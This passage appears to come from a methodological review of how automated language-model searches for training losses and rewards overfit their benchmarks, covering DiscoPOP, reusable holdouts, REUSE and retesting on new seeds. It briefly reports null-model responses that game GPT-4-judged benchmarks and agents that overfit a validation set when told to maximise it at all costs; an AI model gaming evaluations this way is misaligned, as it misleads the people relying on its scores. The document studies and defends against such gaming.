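| Starting model, raw | 79.27 ± 1.24 | 78.72 ± 1.26 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 1 | KTO, 78.81 ± 1.25 | 0.3 |
| Starting model, length-controlled | 65.18 ± 0.32 | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 4.2 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | DPO, 63.34 ± 0.30 | 4.2 |

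The first row shows the improvement that Lu and colleagues highlight in their introduction. The difference of 1.98 points is 1.4 times its standard error, which would not be convincing even for a loss chosen in advance. DiscoPOP's lead over the strongest baseline in each column is too small to distinguish from noise in three of the four comparisons. The exception is the length-controlled result against the starting model, which would remain significant after a correction for all 28 combinations of seven losses and four measures.

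Seven is the right count only if no luck from the first stage carried over to AlpacaEval. The questions were new, but Lu and colleagues do not mention retraining models with the seven losses, so a lucky training seed that helped a model reach the list could have helped it again on AlpacaEval. On the other hand, the Bonferroni correction may be too strict because it adjusts for picking the highest score. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP partly for its novelty, and PADLL beat it in three of the four columns.

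The researchers call DiscoPOP's performance "state-of-the-art" in their abstract, but they also write that DiscoPOP, PADLL and AQFL do not differ significantly from one another, except on the length-controlled comparison with the starting model, where DiscoPOP is best. Even this exception is doubtful, because DiscoPOP leads AQFL there by 0.77 points, which gives a *z* of about 1.65 and a one-sided *p* of 0.05 before any correction for choosing among seven losses.

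### What the standard errors cover

The appendix says the standard errors come from the AlpacaEval software. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the standard error of a win rate measures how much the judge's preferences vary across instructions. It does not include variation from retraining the model, and the appendix mentions no repeated training for the chat task. The example commands in Lu and colleagues' released code also generate only one set of answers per model.

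The standard errors in the raw columns may be too large for comparing two losses, because both models answer the same instructions. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5 across instructions, *z* for the headline comparison would rise from 1.4 to 2.0 and the corrected *p* would fall to 0.16. The result would pass only if the correlation reached about 0.67. AlpacaEval saves every individual judgement, so the researchers could calculate the correct figure from their files.

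The length-controlled errors, by contrast, seem too small. Dubois and colleagues explain that the software fits a formula that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions. On the summarisation task, Lu and colleagues had no values for difficulty and left out that term, so the prediction is the same for every post. The printed errors then fell below 0.001, even though there were only 694 posts and the raw errors were between 1 and 1.6 points.

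A real sampling error would not vanish this way. The printed figure probably measures how much the predictions differ between instructions and leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted formula. If the length-controlled scores are about as uncertain as the raw ones, *z* for DiscoPOP's one significant result drops from 4.2 to about 1.0.

Two teams trained DPO models with the same loss, but the models' length-controlled scores against the starting model are 63.34 and 59.88. On the printed errors, that difference of 3.46 points would be a *z* of 6.8. DiscoPOP's length-controlled gain over DPO is 1.84 points, about half as large. The official model may differ in more than its seed, so 3.46 points could overstate how much scores vary by chance between training runs. Without repeated runs, though, nobody can tell whether DiscoPOP's gain comes from the loss.

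### Summaries and film reviews

For summarisation, the researchers trained on about 8,000 examples and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' summaries with human-preferred ones and with the starting model's. DiscoPOP did slightly worse than DPO on three of the four measures. Against the human-preferred summaries, it won 87.63% of comparisons and DPO won 88.27%. On the fourth measure, the length-controlled comparison with the starting model, DiscoPOP led by 55.10% to 54.64%. None of the raw differences between the two methods is larger than its standard error.

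The film-review task used a much smaller model, GPT-2, and a separate classifier scored how positive each review was. The researchers varied β and plotted this score against how far the model had moved from its starting point. At β values of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, DiscoPOP produced more positive reviews than DPO while moving less. At 0.5 and 1, both methods did worse, although DiscoPOP generally still scored higher. The researchers averaged the results over ten sets of generated text, which reduces sampling noise but does not replace repeated training.

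DiscoPOP was also less reliable at extreme values of β. The model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews at β = 0.01, and training collapsed at 2.5 and above. Lu and colleagues think this happened because the search used only β = 0.05. They had also rewritten GPT-4's code for this task, because the original did not apply β consistently. The two versions are identical at 0.05, but at other values they were testing a loss they had partly designed.

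This is the best evidence for DiscoPOP that does not depend on GPT-4's judgement. But it covers only a small model and a narrow task, and the researchers still chose which loss to name after the results were in.

### Earlier and later use of the two benchmarks

MT-Bench had influenced the setup before GPT-4 proposed any losses. Lu and colleagues built on a published training recipe for Zephyr 7B Gemma, which had the best MT-Bench score among models of its size when it came out, and kept the recipe's settings for every new loss. If Zephyr's developers used MT-Bench to choose those settings, they probably suit DPO on that benchmark, which would give this baseline an advantage over the new losses.

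Later researchers still used AlpacaEval to compare preference losses. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines improvements from several earlier losses, reports results with the benchmark's default judging template. It allowed answers of up to 4,096 tokens, while Lu and colleagues limited them to 1,024. The two papers' win rates are therefore not directly comparable, but anyone designing a new loss can learn from both which ideas scored well.

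Two later automated searches used different tests to choose their winners. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2025) searched for preference losses on simulated robot tasks, partly because testing on language models is expensive and noisy. They used what they learned to design a loss for a language model, and report that it significantly outperformed existing ones. Jakob Foerster worked on both this paper and DiscoPOP.

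*AutoPref* (2026) uses a loop much like DiscoPOP's. Its losses train neural networks to solve combinatorial problems, such as planning short routes. A program can measure route length directly, so this kind of search doesn't need a judge. Both searches can still overfit their own selection tasks, but they don't add to the selection pressure on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

### One judge behind both benchmarks

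A second benchmark is a weaker check when it shares a source of error with the first. GPT-4 proposed the losses, graded the MT-Bench answers and judged the summaries, while GPT-4 Turbo judged the AlpacaEval answers. If these judges reward something that people do not value, a loss that encourages it will do well on all three evaluations.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a quarter of the variance in candidates' MT-Bench scores comes from real quality, a quarter from features that raise the judge's scores but that people don't value, and half from luck. If these parts are independent and normally distributed, a winner that leads the average candidate by 8 points should lead by 4 on a new benchmark with the same judge and scale. The new benchmark corrects for luck but not for the judge's bias, so people would see an improvement of only 2 points.

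Length is the best-known feature of this kind. AlpacaEval's documentation reports that when two answers clearly differed in length, human annotators chose the longer one 64% of the time. One of its GPT-4 judges did so 68% of the time, and another with a different prompt did so 74% of the time. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes the effect to longer answers containing more information, which it separates from qualities such as correctness. Some preference for length may therefore be reasonable.

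In the DiscoPOP results, DPO's win rate against the starting model was 78.72% before the length correction and 63.34% after it, so the correction removed about half of its advantage over 50%. DiscoPOP's win rate fell by a similar amount. MT-Bench has no such correction, so the search could have favoured losses that made answers longer.

AlpacaEval 2.0 can be gamed even after correcting for length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that give the same irrelevant response to every question. The best reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 9.55 on the first turn of MT-Bench, while the top verified models had 57.5% and 8.96. Simple attempts to persuade the judge scored below 1% on AlpacaEval, so training with an ordinary preference loss is unlikely to produce such a response by accident. Still, a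 high score from a GPT-4 judge is not enough to show that answers are good.

### What replaced MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

Two months before the DiscoPOP paper, LMSYS (2024), the group behind MT-Bench, introduced Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark with 500 prompts, and compared it with the older benchmarks on 20 leading models. MT-Bench gave non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals for only 22.6% of model pairs, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 87.4% for Arena-Hard. Those 20 models came from different companies and varied widely in ability. Training the same starting model with two different losses usually produces a much smaller difference, so MT-Bench was poorly suited to ranking 100 losses.

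Arena-Hard still uses a language model as its judge, and the best null model of Zheng, Pang and colleagues scored 83.0% on the benchmark, slightly above the leading verified model at the time. AlpacaEval is out of date, as Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* dates its last official leaderboard to 27 December 2024.

Chatbot Arena avoids the shared judge by asking people to vote between answers from two anonymous models. Its operator, Arena, has added an adjustment for length, headings, bold text and lists, because formatting can influence human voters too. Collecting enough votes for a new model takes weeks or months, according to Zheng, Pang and colleagues, so a search could not score 100 candidates this way. Votes could help confirm a single winner, as long as the developers do not test undisclosed variants and publish only the best.

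## Allowing for candidates that learn from earlier scores

Bonferroni and the other corrections for a fixed list of candidates are not valid for a search like DiscoPOP's, even with an exact candidate count, because GPT-4 was given earlier MT-Bench scores before it wrote each new loss.

### Why the candidate count is too small

A benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn at random will contain slightly too many questions of some kinds and too few of others. Some losses will suit that mixture better than they suit questions in general. A loss written before any scores are known can match the mixture only by luck, but a search that uses earlier scores can move towards losses that suit it, because each score gives a little information about the questions in the set.

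The tenth candidate then depends on the test data. If the researchers had drawn different questions, the first nine scores would have been different, and the language model would have proposed a different tenth candidate. Dividing the error budget by ten accounts only for the ten candidates that the search tested, not for the others it would have tested if the earlier scores had been different.

The search described earlier tried 100 useless changes to a loss and combined the fifty or so that happened to raise the score. It tested 101 candidates, but correcting for 101 removed less than half of its 40-point false gain. The final candidate could have been any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of changes, and the search in effect picked the best of them. Correcting for 2¹⁰⁰ independent candidates subtracts about 80 points, or about twice the false gain. This correction is too large because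 most combinations share many changes and therefore have similar scores.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) generalizes this way of counting. If everything a researcher has learned from the test data fits into *k* bits, there are at most 2^*k* analyses the researcher might run next. If each of them, fixed in advance, would mislead with probability at most β, the chance of being misled is at most 2^*k* × β.

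The rule applies however the researcher or the program chooses the next step. Giving the search less feedback keeps the correction small. After nine candidates, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible histories if the search receives only "better" or "not better" each time, compared with about 10²⁷ if it receives scores between 0 and 1 to three decimal places.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

The reusable holdout puts this idea into practice. Dwork and colleagues designed it for a researcher who has a training set to explore freely and a holdout set that only a program, called Thresholdout, can read. The researcher submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the program compares its values on the two sets. If the values are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, the researcher has overfitted the training set, and the program returns the holdout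 value with random noise added.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's record. Here it keeps the answers from depending much on any one holdout example. With *n* holdout examples, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, as long as the researcher overfits at most about *n*² times. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this cap on overfitting as a limitation of the method. In a search for losses, the training set would correspond to development tasks and the holdout to a reserved group of tasks. A search that overfit its development tasks would reach the cap sooner than one whose gains carried over to the reserved tasks.

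*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a simpler method for machine learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the team learns nothing from a small lucky gain.

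The margin also limits how much a team can learn in total. With a margin of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best score can improve only about 20 times, so a short list of those improvements describes the whole history. By counting the possible lists, Blum and Hardt show that the leaderboard's error is at most of order (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) for *k* submissions and *n* test examples. On an ordinary leaderboard, such as the one used by the competition host Kaggle, the error can grow with √*k*. No method can guarantee an error of lower order than √(log *k* / *n*), even if the teams fix all their submissions in advance.

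These guarantees require large test sets. By the same counting argument, guaranteeing an error below 0.10 with 95% confidence takes about 40,000 test examples for 100 submissions and a margin of 0.05. Actual errors can be far smaller than the bound. When Blum and Hardt attacked both systems, Kaggle's leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias. On real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the two leaderboards were almost the same.

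### How REUSE divides the error budget

Sun and colleagues developed a stricter method, REUSE, for agents that modify themselves. It can be used in any search that keeps a current best system and tries to replace it. The search needs a fixed evaluation set that wasn't used to build the starting system, and separate development data that the proposer can use freely. For tasks with a pass or fail result, each round works as follows.

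1. The proposer writes up to *K* candidates, using the development data and the earlier promotion decisions. It never sees a score from the evaluation set.
2. REUSE runs each candidate and the current system on the same evaluation tasks. It keeps only the tasks on which one succeeds and the other fails.
3. A sign test gives the probability that the candidate would win at least as many of those tasks if a coin toss settled each one.
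4. The candidate passes if this p-value is no more than half of its error budget.
5. If several candidates pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest average gain. The proposer learns which candidate won, or that none did.
6. REUSE uses the other half of the budget to calculate a lower limit for the size of the improvement, and does not show it to the proposer.

The size of the budget accounts for adaptive reuse. Suppose the search has made *p* promotions before round *t*. Those promotions could have happened in C(*t* − 1, *p*) different sets of rounds, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose *p* rounds out of *t* − 1. Each promotion could have gone to any of *K* candidates. There are therefore C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^*p* possible histories, and each could lead to *K* new candidates. REUSE gives all these possible comparisons an equal share:

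budget per candidate = α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)]

Here α is the family-wise error rate the researcher accepts for the whole search. The factors *t*(*t* + 1) and (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) divide α among all possible rounds and numbers of promotions, so the total never exceeds α however long the search lasts.

With α = 0.05 and *K* = 8, the two extremes of a short search look like this:

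- In round 1, each candidate's budget is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 1 × 8), or about 0.0016.
- In round 10, after two promotions, it is 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512), or about 2 in a billion.

The second budget is about 760,000 times smaller, but meeting it takes only modestly more evidence. If the candidate and the current system differ on 100 tasks, the candidate has to win 67 of them in round 1 and 80 in round 10. A Bonferroni correction for the 1,600 candidates in a 200-round search would require 71 wins in every round.

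Some such increase is necessary. For a class of promotion rules similar to REUSE's, Sun and colleagues prove that a proposer can force a false promotion if the threshold rises too slowly, even when it sees only promotion decisions. Their hypothetical proposer adds a different quirk to each slightly improved candidate and records which ones are promoted. It then submits a candidate that combines all the quirks from the promoted ones. These quirks raise the candidate's score on the evaluation set, although they have no real value. The search that combined fifty useless changes worked the same way, but used scores instead of decisions.

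### What happened on Covertype

The main test of REUSE was an ordinary classification problem, so it is only indirect evidence about searches for losses or rewards. The classifiers predicted whether a patch of land had one particular type of forest cover, using the Covertype data set. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's type, settings or input features. Each method reused the same 2,000 evaluation examples throughout a run. Sun and colleagues measured true gains on 50,000 other examples and ran every method with 30 seeds. They then repeated the experiment with 10,000 evaluation examples.

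| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True final gain (points) | Overstatement (points) | True final gain with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of *K*, any gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 | 7.19 |
| Test at 0.05 for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 | 7.19 |

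Plain best-of-*K* promoted the highest-scoring candidate whenever it beat the current system. Of its 390 promotions, 75 were false, meaning that the new system was no better than the old one on the 50,000 other examples. The worst false promotion made the system 0.89 points worse. Yet the final systems were 7.04 points better than the starting one on average, and the reused examples overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. Ignoring adaptive reuse would therefore have made almost no difference to a developer who wanted only a good final system, but it would have misled one who wanted to know which changes had helped.

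The REUSE and Bonferroni searches differed in more than their corrections, so the corrections alone may not explain REUSE's large advantage in the table. REUSE first screened its candidates on 20,000 development examples and submitted only those that did convincingly better there. In a follow-up with ten new seeds, it used the evaluation set about four times per run. The Bonferroni search tested its candidates in every round, with an error budget divided among all 1,600.

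Sun and colleagues also ran a version of REUSE that tested its best development candidate in every round. With 2,000 examples, this version averaged 1.0 promotions per run, compared with 1.3 for the Bonferroni search. With 10,000 examples, the averages were 3.3 and 6.5. Much of REUSE's advantage in the table therefore seems to come from screening, which a search with a Bonferroni correction could also use. The Bonferroni guarantee does not cover a proposer that sees every evaluation score, as this one did, but the search made no false promotions in any of its 60 runs on this task.

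The gain that REUSE could guarantee was also much smaller than the gain it achieved. With 2,000 examples, the better of its two lower limits on the total gain averaged 3.1 points, while the true gain averaged 7.0.

### When a suite allows many rankings

The Ladder and REUSE both evaluate candidates by a single number, but many benchmarks also publish results for each task. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that publishing these results can remove much of the protection.

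A leaderboard that ranks submissions by one total score has to reveal something new only when a submission sets a record. If there are several scores, a submission can set a record under one weighting but not under another. Suppose three losses score 90 and 10, 60 and 60, and 10 and 90 on two games. The first is best if only the first game counts, the second if both count equally, and the third if only the second game counts. A leaderboard that supports every weighting therefore has to reveal something about all three.

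Allouah and Duchi calculate how many test examples a benchmark needs in the worst case to keep the best score accurate under every weighting of its criteria. If the number of criteria stays fixed, the requirement grows with log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches order log *k*, the requirement grows with √*k*. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by ten.

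Publishing only the winner's name does not avoid the √*k* requirement. Restricting the weightings helps more. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, it takes on the order of *k* criteria to reach the same difficulty.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They created thousands of artificial systems that sent each prompt to one of two real models at random, then combined the systems that did well on the leaderboard. They counted a trial as producing a false winner if the final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard showed only record totals, an average of 48.5% of trials produced a false winner. The rate rose to 95.2% when it showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. These were deliberate attacks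 with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development produces false winners.

Searches for losses and rewards often use suites that are easy to reweight. On MinAtar, for example, researchers can average raw scores, divide each score by a baseline's, or count the games on which a candidate wins, and these choices can favour different candidates. The weighting of MT-Bench's eight small categories can also change which candidate wins. A proposer that reads all eight category scores can learn much more about the questions than one that sees only the total. A researcher who chooses the weighting after the search also has more possible winners to pick from.

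The safest approach is to fix one weighting before the search and let the proposer see only the total, or only the promotion decision. However, the proposer then loses the scores for individual games, which can help it work out why a candidate failed. Showing it detailed results on development tasks and only decisions on the others keeps some of that benefit. The theorem does not give a safe number of games, because it concerns the number of test examples within each task and leaves its constants unspecified.

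### Evidence that reuse did little harm

Measured overfitting has usually been much smaller than these worst-case results allow. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. According to Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11% to 14% lower on the new ImageNet images, but the models kept their ranking. Differences between the old and new images explain most of the drop. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

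Researchers have suggested several explanations. Models for the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so thousands of submissions may behave like far fewer independent ones. Having many possible classes also makes a test set harder to exploit. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers mainly respond to convincing improvements over the previous best, as they would if they were using the Ladder.

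Another explanation is that successful methods are easy to describe. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* with research agents built on Claude Opus. In each iteration, one agent edited a training script, trained a model and received its score on a validation set whose examples the agent could not read. It ran for up to several hundred iterations on each of eight tasks. These included image classification, language modelling and training a reward model to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Scores on a second hidden set stayed close to the validation scores throughout.

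A second agent then summarised each record-setting strategy in at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. A third agent used the summary and the training data to build a new model, without access to the original code or the validation set. The new model came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 strategies. With an empty summary, the third agent only matched the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries did contain useful information.

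Bertran and colleagues also reran the search and told the first agent only whether each model beat the previous best. The agent did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. This is encouraging for methods such as the Ladder and REUSE because it suggests that hiding the scores need not slow a search.

The same agents overfitted when the researchers let them read the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. Fresh agents with summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of those 38 results. They also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so the test detects this kind of overfitting but gives some false alarms.

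In their October 2026 study, Fregonara and colleagues also found that tuning every model on the test set barely changed the models' ranking. This holds only if all the models are tuned that way, since a model tuned on the test set still gains an advantage over one tuned on validation data. Tuning on the test set also had a larger effect on a text task with only about 4,000 examples in total, where test-set and validation tuning gave the same test score in just 13% of runs, far fewer than on CIFAR-10.

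Their experiment provides limited evidence about adaptive reuse because no setting depended on an earlier score. Fregonara and colleagues cite separate work in which Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to choose the next setting, substantially overfitted a validation set.

### Which findings apply to a suite of a few tasks

The reassuring studies mostly used thousands of test examples, and their conclusions are about new examples from a similar source. Even the smallest validation sets that Bertran and colleagues used had 5,000 examples, whereas MinAtar has only five games for judging a discovered objective.

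Bertran and colleagues calculate an error limit for an agent that makes at most 50 submissions and receives only word of whether each one is an improvement. With 5,000 examples, the limit is about 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 80 independent questions, as many as MT-Bench has, the same formula gives 19 and 37 points. With five games, it gives 75 points at the first improvement and more than 100, which is the whole scale, at the seventh.

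REUSE could never promote a candidate on a suite of five pass-or-fail games. Even a candidate that won all five would have a p-value of 1/32, and the sign test in round 1 requires a p-value below 0.0008. A candidate that wins every task needs at least 11 tasks to pass in round 1, and at least 30 to pass in round 10 after two promotions. The version for numerical scores does not help, because its margin of error with five games is wider than the whole range of possible gains.

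Adding seeds would not help, because the guarantee would then cover only new runs of the same five games. Researchers hardly need REUSE for that, since they can use fresh seeds in every round without extra compute.

Short descriptions also offer less protection when a benchmark has only a few games. Most discovered losses fit on a line or two, which leaves little room to memorise the answers to 5,000 questions, but fitting four games takes much less information. If a useless change is equally likely to help or harm each game, about one in 16 such changes will help on all four. A fresh agent given a description of such a change would reproduce its success on the same games, so Bertran and colleagues' test would not detect the problem. OPEN appears to have overfitted to four MinAtar games, which suggests that the risk is real.

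The result about hiding scores may carry over better, depending on how much the candidates differ. Bertran and colleagues think their agents needed only one bit because they were choosing between strategies with clearly different effects. The differences in DiscoPOP's search were often so small that an answer of "better" or "not better" would mostly reflect noise. The search would first need more training runs for each loss, or more questions.

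### Treating a line of papers as one long search

A series of papers on the same benchmark is structured like an adaptive search, because each team can read the published scores before proposing a method. However, a corrected p-value for the whole series is difficult to calculate.

Ten papers could share a benchmark and still leave further progress possible to demonstrate if an independent host kept a large set of tasks secret, let each of ten teams submit one method, and announced only whether it beat the current best. If five of the first nine methods had succeeded, REUSE would give the tenth a budget of 0.05 / (110 × 42 × 126), or about 9 in 100 million. The tenth method would then have to win 77 of 100 tasks on which it and the current best differed.

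Published research on MinAtar and Brax does not follow these rules. The tasks are public, so a team can test its ideas on them privately as often as it likes, and nobody knows how many unsuccessful attempts went unpublished. Papers also report exact scores for each game.

When several teams work at once, Blum and Hardt's simplest design gives each team its own Ladder and assumes that nobody competes under several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples must grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Research groups that exchange results resemble one competitor with several accounts. Blum and Hardt's more cautious design compares every submission with one shared ranking, so it does not need the assumption about accounts, but all the groups would have to submit to the same host.

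Another way to estimate the effect is to count only the information a later project inherited. For example, the 2025 comparison by Goldie and colleagues seems to have inherited five learning rates from the OPEN experiments. If the researchers had originally picked each rate from ten options, there would have been 100,000 possible sets, or about 17 bits of information. Two scores reported to three decimal places can contain more than that. On a benchmark with 5,000 independent examples, a counting argument like Blum and Hardt's would limit the resulting error to about four points with 95% confidence, but on a benchmark of five games it gives no useful limit.

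This estimate works only when we can see what information a candidate inherited, and nobody can count how many bits of a language model's training data shaped its proposals. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had memorised the validation set would bypass both of their limits on information. They found no sign of memorisation in their experiments, where the agents improved gradually and very short summaries gave worse results, but they recommend testing on data collected after the model's training ended.

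## Testing the winner again on new seeds and unseen tasks

A researcher can avoid most of these corrections by freezing the winner and testing it again on data that had no influence on the search. The new test involves only one candidate, so an ordinary comparison with the baseline is valid regardless of whether the search tried ten candidates or 10,000, or whether later candidates built on earlier scores.

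The order of the steps is important:

1. Finish the search and save the winner's code, including every constant.
2. Write down the tasks, seeds, measure of success and number of runs for the new test.
3. Train the winner and the baseline under the same conditions.
4. Publish the result even if the gain has disappeared.

Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions using the same 16 questions. The final score on those questions was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on held-out questions. Scoring only the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points because a precise estimate also requires enough data.

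### What new seeds repair, and what unseen tasks repair

A winner's lead over the baseline can come from a general improvement, a good fit to the selection tasks, or luck in the training runs. Suppose a new loss leads by 12 points, of which 4 come from general improvement, 3 from fit and 5 from luck. Retraining on the same tasks with new seeds should give a lead of about 7 points, because the fit remains, while the expected lead on unseen tasks is 4 points.

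Testing the winner on new seeds is enough to support a claim about the tasks used for selection. A broader claim requires testing on several unseen tasks, since any single one may happen to suit the winner.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used separate seeds for each stage of a reward search. The agents had to solve small grid-world puzzles, and the candidate rewards gave them points for events such as seeing a new view or picking up an object. One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that shifts its proposals towards high-scoring candidates, and another drew candidates at random. Each tried 120 rewards on two puzzles, with three seeds per puzzle. Metoyer then retrained the three best from each search with ten new seeds per puzzle. Scores are average success rates over training.

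| Search | Scores of the three finalists during the search | Scores with new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

CMA-ES seemed clearly better during the search, but its advantage disappeared on retesting. Because of selection bias, scores tend to fall when candidates are retested, but the random-search finalists show that they don't always. All three were retested on the same new seeds, so an easy set of seeds could have raised all their scores.

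Metoyer used the new scores to choose one winner from each search and points out that this made them selection scores too. The final test therefore used another 20 seeds per puzzle and added a third puzzle, KeyCorridorS3R2. Metoyer had picked it before the search by a fixed rule based on how well existing methods did, so no candidate's score influenced the choice.

The CMA-ES winner was not significantly better than the random-search winner on the two puzzles used for selection. It was significantly better on the unseen puzzle, where it also beat two standard methods. However, it solved that puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs, while an older hand-designed reward, with events tailored to the puzzle, solved it in all 20.

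Metoyer also changed one of the selection puzzles by adding a free action that reset the quantities behind the reward. The CMA-ES winner's score fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Testing more seeds on the original puzzle would not have revealed this weakness, because the action did not exist there.

### Why picking a finalist uses up the unseen tasks

Using results on unseen tasks to choose among finalists turns those results into selection scores, as with DiscoPOP. If five finalists are equally good, the highest of their scores should be about 1.16 standard errors too high on average.

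The same thing happens if the researcher sees a poor result on the unseen tasks, changes the loss and tests it again. The second result may be useful for development, but the researcher needs other tasks to confirm it.

A researcher can keep selection from biasing the final test in two ways. One is to choose the winner using only the selection tasks, then test only that winner on the reserved tasks. The other is to divide the reserved tasks into two groups before the search ends, choose a finalist on the first group, and confirm it on the second. Testing all five finalists on the same tasks is also fine if the researcher named the main one beforehand and reports all five results.

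### How RLDiscover narrowed 240 candidates to one

RLDiscover, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, describes a large search that included a second measurement, but it is unclear how fresh that measurement was. They ran a separate search for each of 26 combinations of a task and a learning algorithm. The algorithms were PPO, SAC (soft actor-critic, often used for robot control) and DQN (deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each available action). The table shows a typical SAC search on a robot-movement task.

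| Stage | Candidates | Training for each candidate | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for proposals | 240 | none | not stated |
| First screening | about 230 | one run of 50,000 steps | 37 |
| Second screening | up to 30, 17.5 on average | two runs of 200,000 steps | 21 |
| Final selection | 5 | three runs of one million steps | 29 |
| Published | 1 | | |

The candidate count for one of these searches is about 230, which doesn't match the reported filtering rate. Li and colleagues report that their duplicate filter removed 18% of proposals on average, which would leave about 197 of 240. For 230 to remain, the language model would have had to write about 280.

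The search had stored only one overall score for each of the nine winning PPO and DQN programs, so the researchers trained them again. They recognised that the original scores were biased upward and published the new ones. The new score was lower on seven of the nine tasks, by 0.001 to 0.071 on a scale adjusted for each task, and higher on the other two. The lower scores are consistent with selection bias, but at least seven of nine would fall about 9% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

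The SAC results are harder to trace because the main table marks them all as re-evaluations, but the detailed list includes only eight of the 17 tasks on which the search began from the researchers' own code. The list omits pick-place and push, and on push the researchers report a return 363 times the baseline's.

### Did the second measurement use new seeds?

According to their stated protocol, Li and colleagues did not retest the winner on new seeds. They used seeds 0, 42 and 123 for full-length training, both to choose among the five finalists and to measure the published results. They define a program's quality as its average performance over a fixed set of seeds, so a program that happens to suit those three seeds counts as better under that definition.

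The second measurement reused the same seeds but gave different scores, so the seeds did not fix every detail of training. Metoyer found that runs with the same seed differed between types of processor, and tiny rounding differences can grow over a long training run. The re-evaluation may therefore include some new random variation, but the agents probably started from the same initial values. A winner that suited those values could have kept its advantage, in which case the measured drops in score understate the bias.

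The results for MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, support this reading. An early test of the winner on three seeds gave an average return of −178.6, with two failures. A failed run scores −200, so the successful one must have scored about −135.8. A later test on ten seeds gave an average of −144.9, with these results:

- seeds 0, 42 and 123: −120.7, −141.2 and −200
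- the other seven: −153.9, −124.8, −200, −128.8, −124.4, −134.7 and −120.6

None of the ten matches −135.8. Either the early test used different seeds, or the same seeds gave different results.

The ten-seed test is still the most convincing confirmation in the paper. The winner reached the goal in eight of ten runs and the baseline in none. Without the three seeds used in selection, the winner succeeded in six of seven. Its success rate is still uncertain, since the 95% interval from all ten runs is 44% to 97%. If the true rate is 80%, there is about a 10% chance that at least two of three runs fail, so the earlier result was not very surprising.

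Li and colleagues used more seeds here because runs either solve the task or fail completely. Runs on pick-place behave the same way, but the team kept three seeds for that task. A rule for adding seeds should apply to every task, whatever the first result, because adding them only after disappointing results leaves lucky results unchecked.

### Testing RLDiscover's programs on other tasks

Li and colleagues also took four winning SAC programs, each found by a search on one robot-movement task, and trained them on eight other tasks. Gains are on the adjusted scale, relative to the researchers' own plain implementation.

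| Task used for the search | Other tasks improved | Average change on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 7 of 8 | +0.157 |
| Walker-walk | 7 of 8 | +0.097 |
| Quadruped-walk | 6 of 8 | +0.083 |
| Walker2d | 2 of 8 | −0.134 |

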